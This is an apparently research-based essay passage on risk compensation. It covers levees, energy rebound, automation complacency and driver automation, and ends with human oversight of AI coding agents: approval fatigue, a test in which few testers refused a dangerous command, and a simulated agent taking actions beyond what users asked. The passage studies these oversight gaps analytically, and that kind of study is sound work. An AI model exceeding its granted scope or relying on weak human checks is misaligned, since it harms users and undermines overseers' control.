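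National evidence points the same way for older levees. In *Reversal of the levee effect towards sustainable floodplain management*, Ding, Lin and colleagues combined a national levee database with decades of annual land-cover maps. After levees were built, urban expansion sped up by 62% on the protected flood plains, compared with 29% in the surrounding counties. The county figure includes much of the growth that would have happened anyway, so the levees account for at most part of the 62%.

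The effect weakened over time and has reversed since the late 1970s, which Ding and colleagues attribute to laws that restrict building on flood plains. The reversal is a reason to doubt that development always follows when land is made safer. The team's account of the project, *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains*, also shows counties where urban growth slowed after a levee went up. The team acknowledges that many other influences on urban growth made the levee effect hard to isolate.

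### Which came first, the houses or the levee?

A government may build a levee because a town is already growing or is expected to grow. The expectation of a levee can also cause that growth. *Time Consistent Infrastructure Investments* (Ouazad and Kahn, 2025) quotes the economists Kydland and Prescott, who argued in 1977 that if people know the government will protect a flood plain once enough of them live there, they have a reason to move in beforehand. A comparison of building before and after the levee would then count some of the houses built because of it as part of the original town.

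To make a fairer comparison, Ouazad and Kahn studied the levees built after the US Flood Control Act of 1936, which eventually protected about 5% of the country's land. They compared city neighborhoods just inside the boundary of a protected area with those just outside it, from 1940 to 2010. Only the neighborhoods inside are officially labeled as protected, even though height above the river changes gradually across the boundary. If neighborhoods on the two sides are otherwise alike, a difference that appears after the levee is built should be a response to it.

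House values rose on the protected side in every version of the analysis. In the simplest version, they were about 15% higher than otherwise expected in 1960 and about 9% higher later. Population density rose in some versions and fell in others. Ouazad and Kahn's preferred estimates suggest that both density and construction increased, a response they call a spatial Peltzman effect. But because the direction of the density result depends on the method, it is weak evidence of a large effect on the number of people at risk.

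The rise in house values may overstate the growth in what a flood could destroy, because a house can gain value when the land under it becomes more desirable, and a flood destroys the building but not the location. Protected neighborhoods were also 15% to 21% cheaper to begin with, in 1940, so some of the increase was catching up.

The boundary method also has a weakness, which is that it counts relocated houses twice. If a levee leads a builder to put 100 houses just inside the line instead of just outside it, the gap between the two sides grows by 200, although the city has no more houses than it would have had without the levee. The shift puts more property at risk from a large flood if the houses would otherwise have been built on high ground, but it reduces the danger if they would have been built on an unprotected part of the same flood plain.

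Levees can also shift flood risk to nearby land. Bradt and Aldy (2023) estimate that levees built by the US Army Corps of Engineers add 2.8% to the value of a protected home on average, but reduce the value of nearby unprotected homes by as much as 1.1% because they increase the flood risk there. The net effect depends on how many homes are in each group, so it can't be found by subtracting one percentage from the other. A study that covered only the protected area would miss the loss to unprotected homes. That loss would occur even if no more houses were built, so it would be wrong to attribute all flood damage after a levee's construction to new building.

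People behind a levee may also have less insurance. Longenecker (2019), in *Evaluating the Effects of Induced Development on Flood Hazards and Losses*, compared protected and unprotected residential areas in American cities before and after construction. Levees were associated with more residential value at risk. They also led to the cancellation of required flood insurance, because owners no longer have to buy it once the government accredits the levee. This effect does not depend on anyone feeling safer, since the rule changes for every owner. An uninsured family may be unable to repair its house after a flood.

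### How economists measure induced use

Economists who study energy face the same problem. If a car burns less fuel per mile, each mile costs less and its owner may drive further. The rebound effect is the share of the expected energy saving that such responses use up. *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy* (Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner, 2015) gives the example of an air conditioner that uses 100 kilowatt-hours a year. A more efficient model should save 10 kilowatt-hours, but if its owner runs it more and uses 1 of those 10, the rebound is 10%.

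The rebound effect is the same kind of offset, but in energy use instead of harm. Energy used per mile replaces the failure rate, and miles driven are still the exposure. Economists can measure this response more easily than the response to safer technology because fuel prices keep changing. A driver's fuel cost per mile is the price of fuel divided by the car's efficiency, so cheaper fuel and a more efficient engine should affect her driving in the same way. Researchers can therefore use changes in driving when fuel prices change to predict how much people would drive in a more efficient car.

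They express the answer as an elasticity, the percentage change in driving for a 1% change in its cost. An elasticity of −0.5 means a 1% fall in cost leads to 0.5% more driving, which uses up half the saving. If the elasticity is the same at every cost, its size equals ln m / ln k.

Researchers separate this response from the effect of income by following the same households or regions over time and accounting for changes that affect all of them. Comparing places with cheap and expensive fuel tends to exaggerate the response, because such places differ in other ways, such as how much public transport they have. In the more reliable studies that Gillingham and colleagues selected, the direct rebound for driving and household electricity ranged from about 5% to 40%, with most estimates between 5% and 25%. A Canadian study of driving found 8%, and a German one found 46%, slightly above the 5%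 to 40% range.

The method depends on people responding to fuel efficiency as they do to fuel price. They may pay less attention to efficiency because they do not see it every time they fill the tank, although some studies have found an equal or larger response to it. There is less reason to expect a strong response to the national death rate, which most drivers never see.

The energy figures still allow a rough estimate for roads. Suppose people respond to danger per mile as strongly as they respond to fuel cost, with an elasticity of 0.25, the top of the usual range. The fall in the death rate between 1972 and 2024 would then have induced 39% more driving, but driving actually grew by 161%. From 1921 to 1972, the induced growth would have been 53%, while driving increased nearly 23-fold. The true response to safety is unknown, but it would have to be far stronger than the usual response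 to fuel costs to explain most of the growth.

### When other things improve as well

A product seldom becomes more efficient without changing in other ways. Gillingham and colleagues therefore distinguish a costless improvement that leaves the rest of the product unchanged from one brought about by a policy, which may also change the product's price, size or quality. The costless case isolates the response to efficiency, while the policy's overall effect also includes responses to those other changes.

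Davis analyzed a field trial in which American households received more efficient washing machines. They washed only slightly more clothes, with an elasticity of −0.06. Even this small increase may have had another cause, since the new machines were also larger and gentler on clothes. Davis and colleagues also studied a Mexican program that paid people to replace old appliances. Electricity use fell by only 7% after people replaced a refrigerator, and rose after they replaced an air conditioner. The increase can't be attributed to efficiency alone, because the new appliances may have been bigger or quieter, and the program also gave people money.

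Growth in the use of a safer product cannot be credited to safety alone, because the product may also have improved in other ways. A car with more airbags may also be quieter and more comfortable, and a safer AI model may also be more capable.

### Can the rebound exceed 100%?

In 1865, the economist William Stanley Jevons suggested that using coal more efficiently could increase total coal use. Economists now call this "backfire", meaning a rebound above 100%. Direct rebound of 5% to 25% is far too small to produce it, so those who believe in backfire point to effects in the wider economy. A family that saves on fuel may spend the money on a flight. If American cars use less oil, the world oil price falls and people elsewhere buy more. Greater efficiency could also make whole industries more productive, so the economy grows and uses more energy.

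The price effect cannot cause backfire by itself. Oil becomes cheaper only because total demand has fallen, so the additional purchases can replace some of the saving but never all of it. Gillingham and colleagues suspect that this effect is about 20% to 30% for oil. The dispute is mainly about growth. Energy use and efficiency have both risen enormously over the last century, which fits Jevons's argument but would also be expected if growth had other causes. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to compare two otherwise identical worlds, one with the more efficient technology and one without.

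Economic models have not settled the matter because their results depend heavily on the modeler's assumptions. Backfire can follow if people can easily substitute energy for other goods and inputs, but there may be no rebound at all if they must use energy and those other things in fixed proportions. Simulations of the British economy have produced results ranging from negative rebound to massive backfire.

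Gillingham and colleagues think that energy mostly complements other inputs, which would keep the growth effect small. They judge that the total rebound will not exceed 60% in most cases, with 30% from consumers, 25% from the price effect and 5% from growth. The consumer figure has reasonable evidence behind it, but the growth figure is little more than an informed guess, and they accept that the total could sometimes be larger. So the evidence does not support backfire as a general rule, but does not rule it out for a technology that transforms an economy, as the steam engine did.

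### What a study must observe to find an offset

If researchers have a comparison group, they can replace m with the growth in use where the safer technology is available divided by the growth where it is not. Suppose a safer product reaches some regions early and cuts the failure rate there tenfold. Use quadruples in those regions and triples everywhere else, where the failure rate has not changed. The raw ratio is 0.60, but the safer product increased use by a factor of only 4/3, so the offset is 0.12.

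This requires a direct count of use in both groups, in the same units as the failure rate. Cohen and Einav's study of belt laws, for example, had no figures for how much people walked or cycled. The groups should also have been growing at a similar pace before the change, and the records should begin before anyone could act in anticipation of it. If the safer version was also cheaper or better, researchers need a way to separate those effects from the effect of safety, such as a price change unrelated to safety. They also have to check whether the extra use is new or has only moved from elsewhere.

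Finally, the extra uses may be more dangerous than the old ones, such as trips in the snow. Suppose better brakes make any given trip ten times safer, but the average trip becomes only five times safer because people now go out in worse weather. If the number of trips doubles, 40% of the original harm remains. The offset is 0.43 when calculated from the average improvement, but 0.60 when calculated from the tenfold improvement for a given trip. The second figure is higher because it includes the safety gain lost to riskier trips. To measure that loss, a study has to compare the failure rate before and after for the same kind of trip, as well as the average over all trips.

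## How people watch a machine that rarely fails

People who come to rely on a safer machine may monitor it less well, even if they use it no more than the old one. Researchers call this automation complacency. As the failure rate, p, falls, the share of failures caught in time, d, can fall too.

Suppose a machine fails in 1% of its actions and its supervisor catches 90% of the failures, so 0.10% of actions are uncaught failures. A better version fails in 0.2% of its actions, but the supervisor now catches 40% of the failures. Uncaught failures rise to 0.12% of actions. They would have fallen if the supervisor had still caught more than half.

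The damage from weaker checking has a limit. A supervisor who catches 90% of failures lets 10% through, so uncaught failures rise at most tenfold, even if she stops checking altogether. If the machine's failure rate falls more than tenfold, fewer failures get through even with nobody watching. If she used to catch 99%, the failure rate has to fall more than a hundredfold for the same guarantee.

### When checking stops paying

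A supervisor may have a good reason to check less. Checking an action has a cost, c, mostly in time, and prevents an expected harm of p · d · L, where L is the harm done by an uncaught failure. Checking pays only if

p · d · L > c

Let L be 100, d be 0.9 and c be 0.5. Checking then stops paying once p drops below about 0.56%.

| Failure rate (p) | Does checking pay? | Expected harm per action | Cost of checking | Harm plus checking |
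|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Yes | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.6% | Yes | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 0.5% | No | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.1% | No | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.05% | No | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |

When the failure rate halves from 1% to 0.5%, harm per action rises fivefold because the supervisor stops checking. She is still right to stop, because harm and checking together total 0.50, compared with 0.55 if she kept checking. Harm does not return to its original level until the failure rate reaches 0.1%, so a moderate improvement in the machine can leave more harm than either no improvement or a large one. In practice, harm would probably rise more gradually, since some actions are riskier than others and a sensible supervisor would stop checking the safest ones first.

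The argument for stopping also assumes that the supervisor bears all the harm. If half of it falls on other people, she will stop checking at any failure rate below 1.1%. At a rate of 1%, the total cost is then 1.00 per action, compared with 0.60 if she kept checking. An employee who approves an AI agent's actions for a company may well bear only part of the harm.

She also has to know the failure rate, which is hard to learn from experience when failures are rare. At a rate of 0.6%, where checking is still worthwhile, she has a 55% chance of seeing no failures in 100 actions. If she sees none, she could easily conclude that the machine does not fail.

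### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, built a similar model of a recruiter and then tested it. In the model, a machine gives each job candidate a score, s, between 0 and 1. Scores follow the density a·s^(a−1) for good candidates and a·(1 − s)^(a−1) for bad ones, so a higher a means a more precise machine. The recruiter can decide from the score alone, or put in effort C and learn for certain whether the candidate is good. She makes the effort only when the score leaves her unsure, which means that the probability of the candidate being good is between C and 1 − C.

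A more precise machine leaves her unsure less often. If half the candidates are good and C is 0.2, the model gives these results:

| Accuracy of the machine alone | Decisions left to the machine | Wrong decisions overall |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (pure chance) | 0% | 0% |
| 65% | 10% | 1.4% |
| 75% | 40% | 4.0% |
| 87.5% | 74% | 3.7% |
| 97% | 94% | 1.2% |

Machines of middling accuracy lead to the most mistakes, although the combined loss from effort and mistakes falls with each improvement in accuracy. These results depend heavily on the assumption that effort always produces the right answer. In the first row, for example, the machine is useless, so the recruiter does all the work herself and never makes a mistake.

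Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelance platform and asked each to judge 44 applications for a job that required mathematical ability. The first 12 were practice, with feedback. He paid the recruiters their usual rate plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so he knew the right answers. He randomly gave each recruiter either no AI or an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always, and told those with an AI roughly how accurate it was.

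| | Recruiters' accuracy | Decisions that followed the AI | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72.3% | – | 20 |
| 75% AI | 75.4% | 53% | 30 |
| 85% AI | 74.4% | 74% | 19 |
| Perfect AI | 84.8% | 85% | 19 |

Recruiters with the worse AI were one percentage point more accurate than those with the better one, a gap that could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The evidence for a real difference comes from a ten-point score that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, and even there the p-value was 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the adjustments.

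The difference in time is much clearer. Recruiters with the better AI spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no AI, while those with the worse AI spent ten seconds longer. So the experiment is better evidence that people work harder with an AI they distrust than that a good AI makes them careless, which is what the paper's title implies.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, makes a more basic objection. The better AI would have been right 85% of the time by itself, but decisions were right only 74% of the time when a recruiter had the final say. The recruiters overruled good advice more often than they corrected bad advice, so in this task they would have done better to accept every recommendation without reading the applications. The p · d · L formula omits this possibility because it assumes that a checker catches failures without adding new ones.

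Collins also doubts that the gap in accuracy would appear in a repeat of the experiment, though he is more optimistic about the gap in time. The two AIs came with different descriptions as well as different percentages. For instance, one had made "a few mistakes" and the other "some mistakes", so recruiters may have been responding to the wording. He also quotes Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, which reports that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with none. Dell'Acqua's figures show them doing slightly better, though not significantly.

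The worse AI raised accuracy by about 3 points among recruiters who reported a lot of hiring experience and by almost nothing among the rest. With the perfect AI, the experienced recruiters gained less than the others, apparently because they were more inclined to trust their own judgment. These subgroups are small, but the pattern suggests that skeptical experts are useful only when the machine makes mistakes they can recognize.

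### Watching a machine while doing something else

Unlike the recruiters, many people who supervise machines have other tasks to do at the same time. In a flight simulation by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), participants steered and managed fuel while an automated system dealt with malfunctions, and they had to notice any that it missed. They noticed far fewer when the system's reliability stayed constant than when it varied. When monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not reliability varied. The experiment provided the first evidence that complacency affects performance and not just attitudes.

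This fits the idea that people check less when checking takes attention away from other tasks, since they can easily watch a machine when nothing else needs their attention. But the main comparison was between steady and changing reliability, so it doesn't show that people check a machine a little less each time it improves.

Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, combined 18 experiments that varied how much of a task was automated. With more automation, people did better in routine operation and had a lighter workload, but they understood less of what was going on and coped worse when the automation failed. These losses were most likely once the machine went beyond analyzing information and began to choose what to do. A person who copes badly may notice the failure too late to prevent harm, which lowers d, or may let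 it do more damage than necessary, which raises L. Because the experiments did not vary how often the machine failed, they are better evidence about autonomy than about reliability.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such data can predict performance in complex workplaces. They consider complex systems different in kind from simple ones and want researchers to draw design principles from studying complex systems directly. This is a fair objection to assuming that a laboratory effect will be the same size in a control room, but it is not a reason to expect the effect to disappear there.

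Professional skill does not seem to remove complacency. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of the research, finds it in experts as well as beginners and concludes that simple practice does not overcome it. The review also concludes that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, in which people rely too heavily on a machine's advice and so overlook problems it failed to flag or follow wrong recommendations. This bias can also affect people working in teams.

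### Missing what is seldom there

People can also miss a rare failure while they are actively looking for it. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to find a tool in cluttered images. People missed the tool much more often when few of the images contained one. Later experiments have repeatedly found the same effect. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when they appear in 10% of images or fewer.

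Part of the reason is that people who seldom find anything stop looking sooner. They may also demand stronger evidence before they report a target. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, contrasts this with another response to rarity, in which people count borderline cases as targets once clear ones become scarce. A supervisor of a reliable machine might therefore raise more false alarms over trivial oddities. According to the abstract, the feedback people receive may be a reason for the difference.

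The effect also occurs outside psychology laboratories. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence of it in trained radiologists, airport security officers and drivers watching for hazards. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* puts the miss rate in breast-cancer screening at 20% to 30%, and estimates that about half of those misses may occur because cancer is rare in the scans. The estimate comes from cases chosen for a study, so it is only a rough guide to ordinary screening.

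In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs used millions of searches from an airport security game with 78 kinds of illegal item to study targets much rarer than a laboratory can easily provide. Players spotted 92% of items that appeared in more than 1% of searches, but only 27% of those that appeared in less than 0.15%, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

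Suppose one kind of item became rarer, falling from 1% of bags to 0.15%, and detection fell from 92% to 27%. Players would then miss 11 per 10,000 bags instead of 8, even though there would be far fewer to find. This is close to the worst case, because it places the item at the edge of each group. At a frequency of 0.05%, players would miss fewer than 4 per 10,000. The two detection rates also come from different items, and the rare ones may have been harder to recognize. Still, they show that a fall in detection as steep as the one in the opening example is plausible.

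Some of these misses may be slips of the finger. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that people who seldom see a target get into the habit of answering quickly, and that many misses disappear when they can correct their last answer. But Becker and colleagues note that the effect persists when people have to wait before they respond, so haste cannot be the whole explanation.

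The checking-cost threshold implies that people should search harder when a rare target matters more, and to some extent they do. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more often when the rewards for different targets were unequal than when all targets earned the same. But when reward and frequency favored different targets, frequency had the stronger effect. So the misses are not purely a sensible way to save effort, and telling a supervisor how much is at stake will probably not restore all of her vigilance.

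### Feedback, inserted failures and other remedies

Most attempts to reduce the rare-target effect have failed. Researchers have tried showing people which parts of an image they had not yet looked at, splitting the image into two halves, and filming people as they searched. Becker and colleagues report that filming improved detection generally but left the difference between rare and common targets as large as before. Adding a second searcher has had mixed results and means paying another salary. Asking people to pick out whatever most resembled a target eliminated the effect, but it also meant that they picked something in every image. When another team then asked people whether the item they had picked really was a target, the effect came back.

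Inserting extra targets works better. In Becker and colleagues' first experiment, 102 students searched for a T among Ls in 250 displays, a tenth of which contained a T. The researchers then added 50 test displays, either half or all of which contained a T, and showed the students the right answer after each one. The students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays without raising more false alarms. An earlier version of the method, tested by Wolfe's group, had also improved detection but increased false alarms.

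In the second experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. When all the tests contained a T, the students became better at finding Ts but no better at finding Os. The third experiment tracked the eye movements of 32 students. Tests raised the share of targets they found from 68.0% to 75.6%, but the students did not inspect more of each display. They looked first at items that resembled the target they had seen most often in the tests. A fourth experiment suggested that the tests work by making targets seem more common rather than by giving feedback.

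Test failures can therefore keep a supervisor alert to kinds of failure that the test designers already know about. The tests need not match real failures exactly, since in the experiment by Wolfe's group the test images showed different guns and knives from the real ones. But even a supervisor who is tested often may be looking in the wrong place when a machine fails in an entirely new way. Tests also take time, and in the first experiment they made up one display in six.

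Airports have used the idea for years. Many countries require threat image projection, which adds a fictitious gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag and tells the screener about it once she spots it. The authorities use the results to train screeners and give extra training to those with low scores. Becker and colleagues think the system may also help screeners find real weapons, but their own evidence comes from students searching for letters. Studies of professionals support the rare-target effect, but there is no equally good evidence that the most promising remedy works in airports, where it is widely used.

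### Drivers with partial automation

Cars provide the largest test of complacency outside the laboratory. Partial automation steers and controls the car's speed continuously, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) studied how drivers' behavior changed as they got used to such a system in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*. They counted a driver as disengaged if she was handling a phone or other electronics, or had taken her hands off the wheel.

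Ten of the volunteers had cars with Pilot Assist, Volvo's partial automation. *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, reports that the drivers were at first about as attentive with it as without it. After a month, they were more than twice as likely to be disengaged while using it as they had been at the start. They were also more than 12 times as likely to have both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually, according to Automotive Fleet.

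The trial is valuable because it followed the same drivers over time, but it included only ten people, and a driver with her hands in her lap may still be watching the road. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* applied the same method to 29 drivers of the Volvo. *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, IIHS's summary of that work and a companion study, concludes that not all drivers pay the close attention the systems require. However, Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe earlier findings as mixed, with a marked increase in glances away from the road in some studies but not in others.

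Even if drivers pay less attention, automation may prevent more crashes than their inattention causes. IIHS (2024) reviewed insurance claims for Nissan and BMW cars to find the net effect. Nissan Rogues with forward-collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's property than Rogues without them. Adding partial automation made no further difference. In BMWs, the emergency features also reduced claims, and partial automation added no significant benefit.

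Insurance data give only a crude measure of the effect of driving automation, because they do not show what kind of road a crash happened on or whether the automation was on. Drivers also use it mostly on highways, where crashes are relatively uncommon. In 2021, interstates carried 26% of American traffic but had 10% of the crashes, so a system that prevented a fifth of interstate crashes would reduce the national total by only 2%.

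Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, therefore used police records from 17 states and looked only at the kinds of crash that partial automation might prevent. Compared with Rogues that had no crash-avoidance features, those with emergency braking and adaptive cruise control ran into the vehicle ahead 54% less often, and those with partial automation did so 62% less often. But the advantage was just as large on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers would seldom use the automation, so something else about the cars or their owners must have contributed. Cicchino suspected the headlights, because Rogues with partial automation were more likely to have good ones and the advantage was greatest in the dark. For BMWs, she found no significant effect on crashes in which the car left its lane.

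These studies do not show that partial automation makes driving more dangerous. They also do not establish that complacency has canceled a safety gain, because lane-centering might add little to emergency braking even with a fully attentive driver. The claims data would look the same whether complacency canceled the feature's whole benefit or the feature had none. The cars date from 2013 to 2019, and newer systems may be better or may monitor drivers more closely.

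The evidence is clearer for features that leave the driver in control. A 2026 study by the Highway Loss Data Institute, an affiliate of IIHS, examined Mazdas from 2015 to 2023. Claims Journal's *HLDI* (2026) reports that benefits grew as the manufacturer combined and updated features such as emergency braking and lane-departure prevention, and CollisionWeek's *HLDI Study Finds Bundled Crash Avoidance Systems on Mazda Vehicles Cut Insurance* (2026) puts the largest reduction in claims at 39%. The average claim became more expensive, partly because sensors are costly to replace and partly because the systems prevented many cheap, low-speed crashes. Emergency braking acts only when a crash is close, so on an ordinary trip it doesn't take over any of the driver's work. In that respect it is more like electronic stability control than anti-lock brakes.

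Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026) reports that the US National Transportation Safety Board blamed two fatal crashes in part on drivers' overreliance on BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free partial automation system. The Board called for stricter performance standards. Without mileage figures, we cannot tell from two crashes whether the system causes more deaths than it prevents.

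Partial automation may be in the most awkward part of the checking-cost table, where the machine works well enough that people stop watching it but still needs to be watched. One solution is to make the machine good enough to need no supervisor. Waymo's robotaxis drive without human supervision under certain conditions, and IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that they have fewer crashes than human drivers. Their safety doesn't depend on a passenger staying alert, but someone still has to notice if the failure rate rises, and the same article warns that current data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

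## Are better-behaved AI models given more autonomy and less oversight?

Coding agents, like partly automated cars, still need somebody to watch them. The agents' developers can count every approval and interruption, so there is more evidence on how people supervise coding agents than on how they supervise most other AI systems.

### Autonomy among users of Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions with agents that run on the company's Claude models. Part of the data comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. At the time, it asked permission before each action by default, but users could turn on full auto-approval.

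| | Earlier, or less experienced users | Later, or more experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (about 10 sessions) | About 9% |
| Longest turns | Under 25 minutes (fall 2025) | Over 45 minutes (January 2026) |
| Median turn | About 45 seconds | About 45 seconds |
| Interventions per session by Anthropic's staff | 5.4 (August) | 3.3 (December) |

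A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The "longest turns" are those at the 99.9th percentile, so only one turn in a thousand lasts longer. Most other turns stayed about the same length, so the growth came from a small number of very ambitious sessions. The longest turns became somewhat shorter again after mid-January. Anthropic suggests two reasons: the number of users doubled by mid-February, and people may have returned from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined work.

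Growing trust is only one possible explanation for the rise in auto-approval. The figures cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study appeared in February must have averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have wanted to give the model more autonomy from the start. Anthropic also released newer models in the months between their first and 750th sessions. And because manual approval was the default, some users may just have changed a setting that never suited them.

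The 39% fall in interventions by Anthropic's staff is also ambiguous. Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same months, and an agent that makes fewer mistakes needs less correction, so the staff may have been watching just as closely as before.

### Why experienced users interrupt more

Experienced users interrupt the agent more often than beginners do, which suggests they haven't just stopped supervising. Anthropic interprets the increase as a change of method. Beginners approve each action in advance, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

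This is a reasonable interpretation, but interruptions are a rough measure of oversight. In Anthropic's sample, users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by cases where Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Some users stopped it because they already had enough help. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without stepping in.

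The rate of interruptions per action also depends on how much the agent does in each turn. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that a prompt from an expert in the task led to about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. Expertise in a task is different from experience with the agent, but if the two went together, beginners would interrupt about once per 100 actions and experienced users about 0.75 times, even though experienced users interrupt more of their turns.

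Interrupting an agent also protects against fewer kinds of mistakes than approving its actions in advance. A user who is watching can redirect an agent that has spent ten minutes rewriting the wrong file, but she can't stop a command that deletes a folder in under a second.

Claude Code sometimes stops to ask the user a question, and on complex tasks it does so more often than users interrupt it. These pauses help when the model recognizes that it is unsure, but they don't protect against mistakes it makes confidently.

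Anthropic also examined about a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude. A person was involved in some way in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Both percentages are probably too high, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions.

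### What people catch when an agent asks permission

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic attributes the high rate largely to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

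But an approval rate is a poor measure of how carefully people check. If one prompt in 1,000 is for a dangerous command, a user who rejects every dangerous command and nothing else approves 99.9% of prompts, and a user who rejects nothing approves 100%. Users may also have refused less often because Claude proposed fewer actions that they did not want. They were not accepting everything, since they rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented before starting work, but people can reject a plan because they disagree about what to build, without thinking it dangerous.

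Anthropic therefore tested directly whether people check the commands they approve. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks in a custom environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in the session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts.

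With this many testers, chance could shift the overall figure by only about two percentage points either way. The artificial setting is a bigger concern. The testers had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than people at work. But the command was clearly dangerous, and many real mistakes are harder to spot.

The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with automation complacency. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Testers who clicked through prompts without reading them may have reached their 50th prompt sooner, which would make the late group more careless on average even if nobody's attention had declined.

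If these testers are typical, human approval caught too few dangerous commands for its decline to matter much. A fall in the catch rate from 17% to 5% raises the number of dangerous commands that get through by only 14%. Removing a check that catches 13.6% of them raises the number by 16%. A user who reads every command carefully would lose far more protection by no longer checking.

### A test in which people did better

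An independent experiment found human approval much more effective. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise a simulated agent for a day of errands such as email and payments. The agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action, a second relied on automated review, and a third wrote rules in advance that allowed, forbade or required a prompt for each type of action.

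The group that wrote rules blocked the smallest share of excessive actions, about 40%, letting through 148 of the 245 its members faced. Compared with that group, the automated review blocked 14.5 percentage points more (roughly 54%), and the people who approved every action blocked 20.1 points more (roughly 60%). In this experiment, human approval did at least about as well as software.

The rules failed mainly because people avoided deciding in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved most of the excessive actions when prompted. Of the 148 excessive actions that were carried out, people had explicitly approved 133.

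The gap between 60% here and 13.6% in Anthropic's test probably has several causes. Yan's participants saw only 18 prompts, and more than a third of the actions were excessive, while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session of routine ones. A dangerous command is easier to miss when it is that rare, and such rarity is closer to ordinary use of a well-behaved agent. Yan's result shows that people can catch many bad actions when prompts are few and problems are common.

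### Is software a better supervisor?

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans. In this mode, software checks the agent's actions in place of the user. On October 22, Anthropic announced that most of its Claude apps would follow. Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode* now lists auto mode as the built-in default in recent versions of Claude Code for the terminal and VS Code.

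Auto mode gives the agent more autonomy but does not necessarily reduce oversight, because software can also stop bad actions. The effect depends on how much oversight each user had before. A quarter of interactive sessions already started with permission prompts turned off, and 62% of users had at some point bypassed prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. For these users, almost any working check is an improvement. If human approval stops 13.6% of dangerous commands where prompts are on, and such commands are equally common in all sessions, human approval stops only about 10% overall.

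When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it conceded that switching to it is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. It still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Anthropic reports that its software stopped far more of the test commands than the testers did. It also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, more than twice the share in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and probably used the two modes for different work. The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged. Flagging more harmless auto mode sessions would by itself lower the share with serious harm in that mode.

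Two other effects could reduce the benefit of a better check. First, people may use the agent more. Suppose software stops half of all dangerous commands, where people had stopped 13.6%. The agent could then take 73% more actions before as many dangerous commands got through as when people did the checking. Second, many users now depend on the same software, so a flaw in it could let the same kind of mistake through for all of them, whereas one person's lapse affects her own project.

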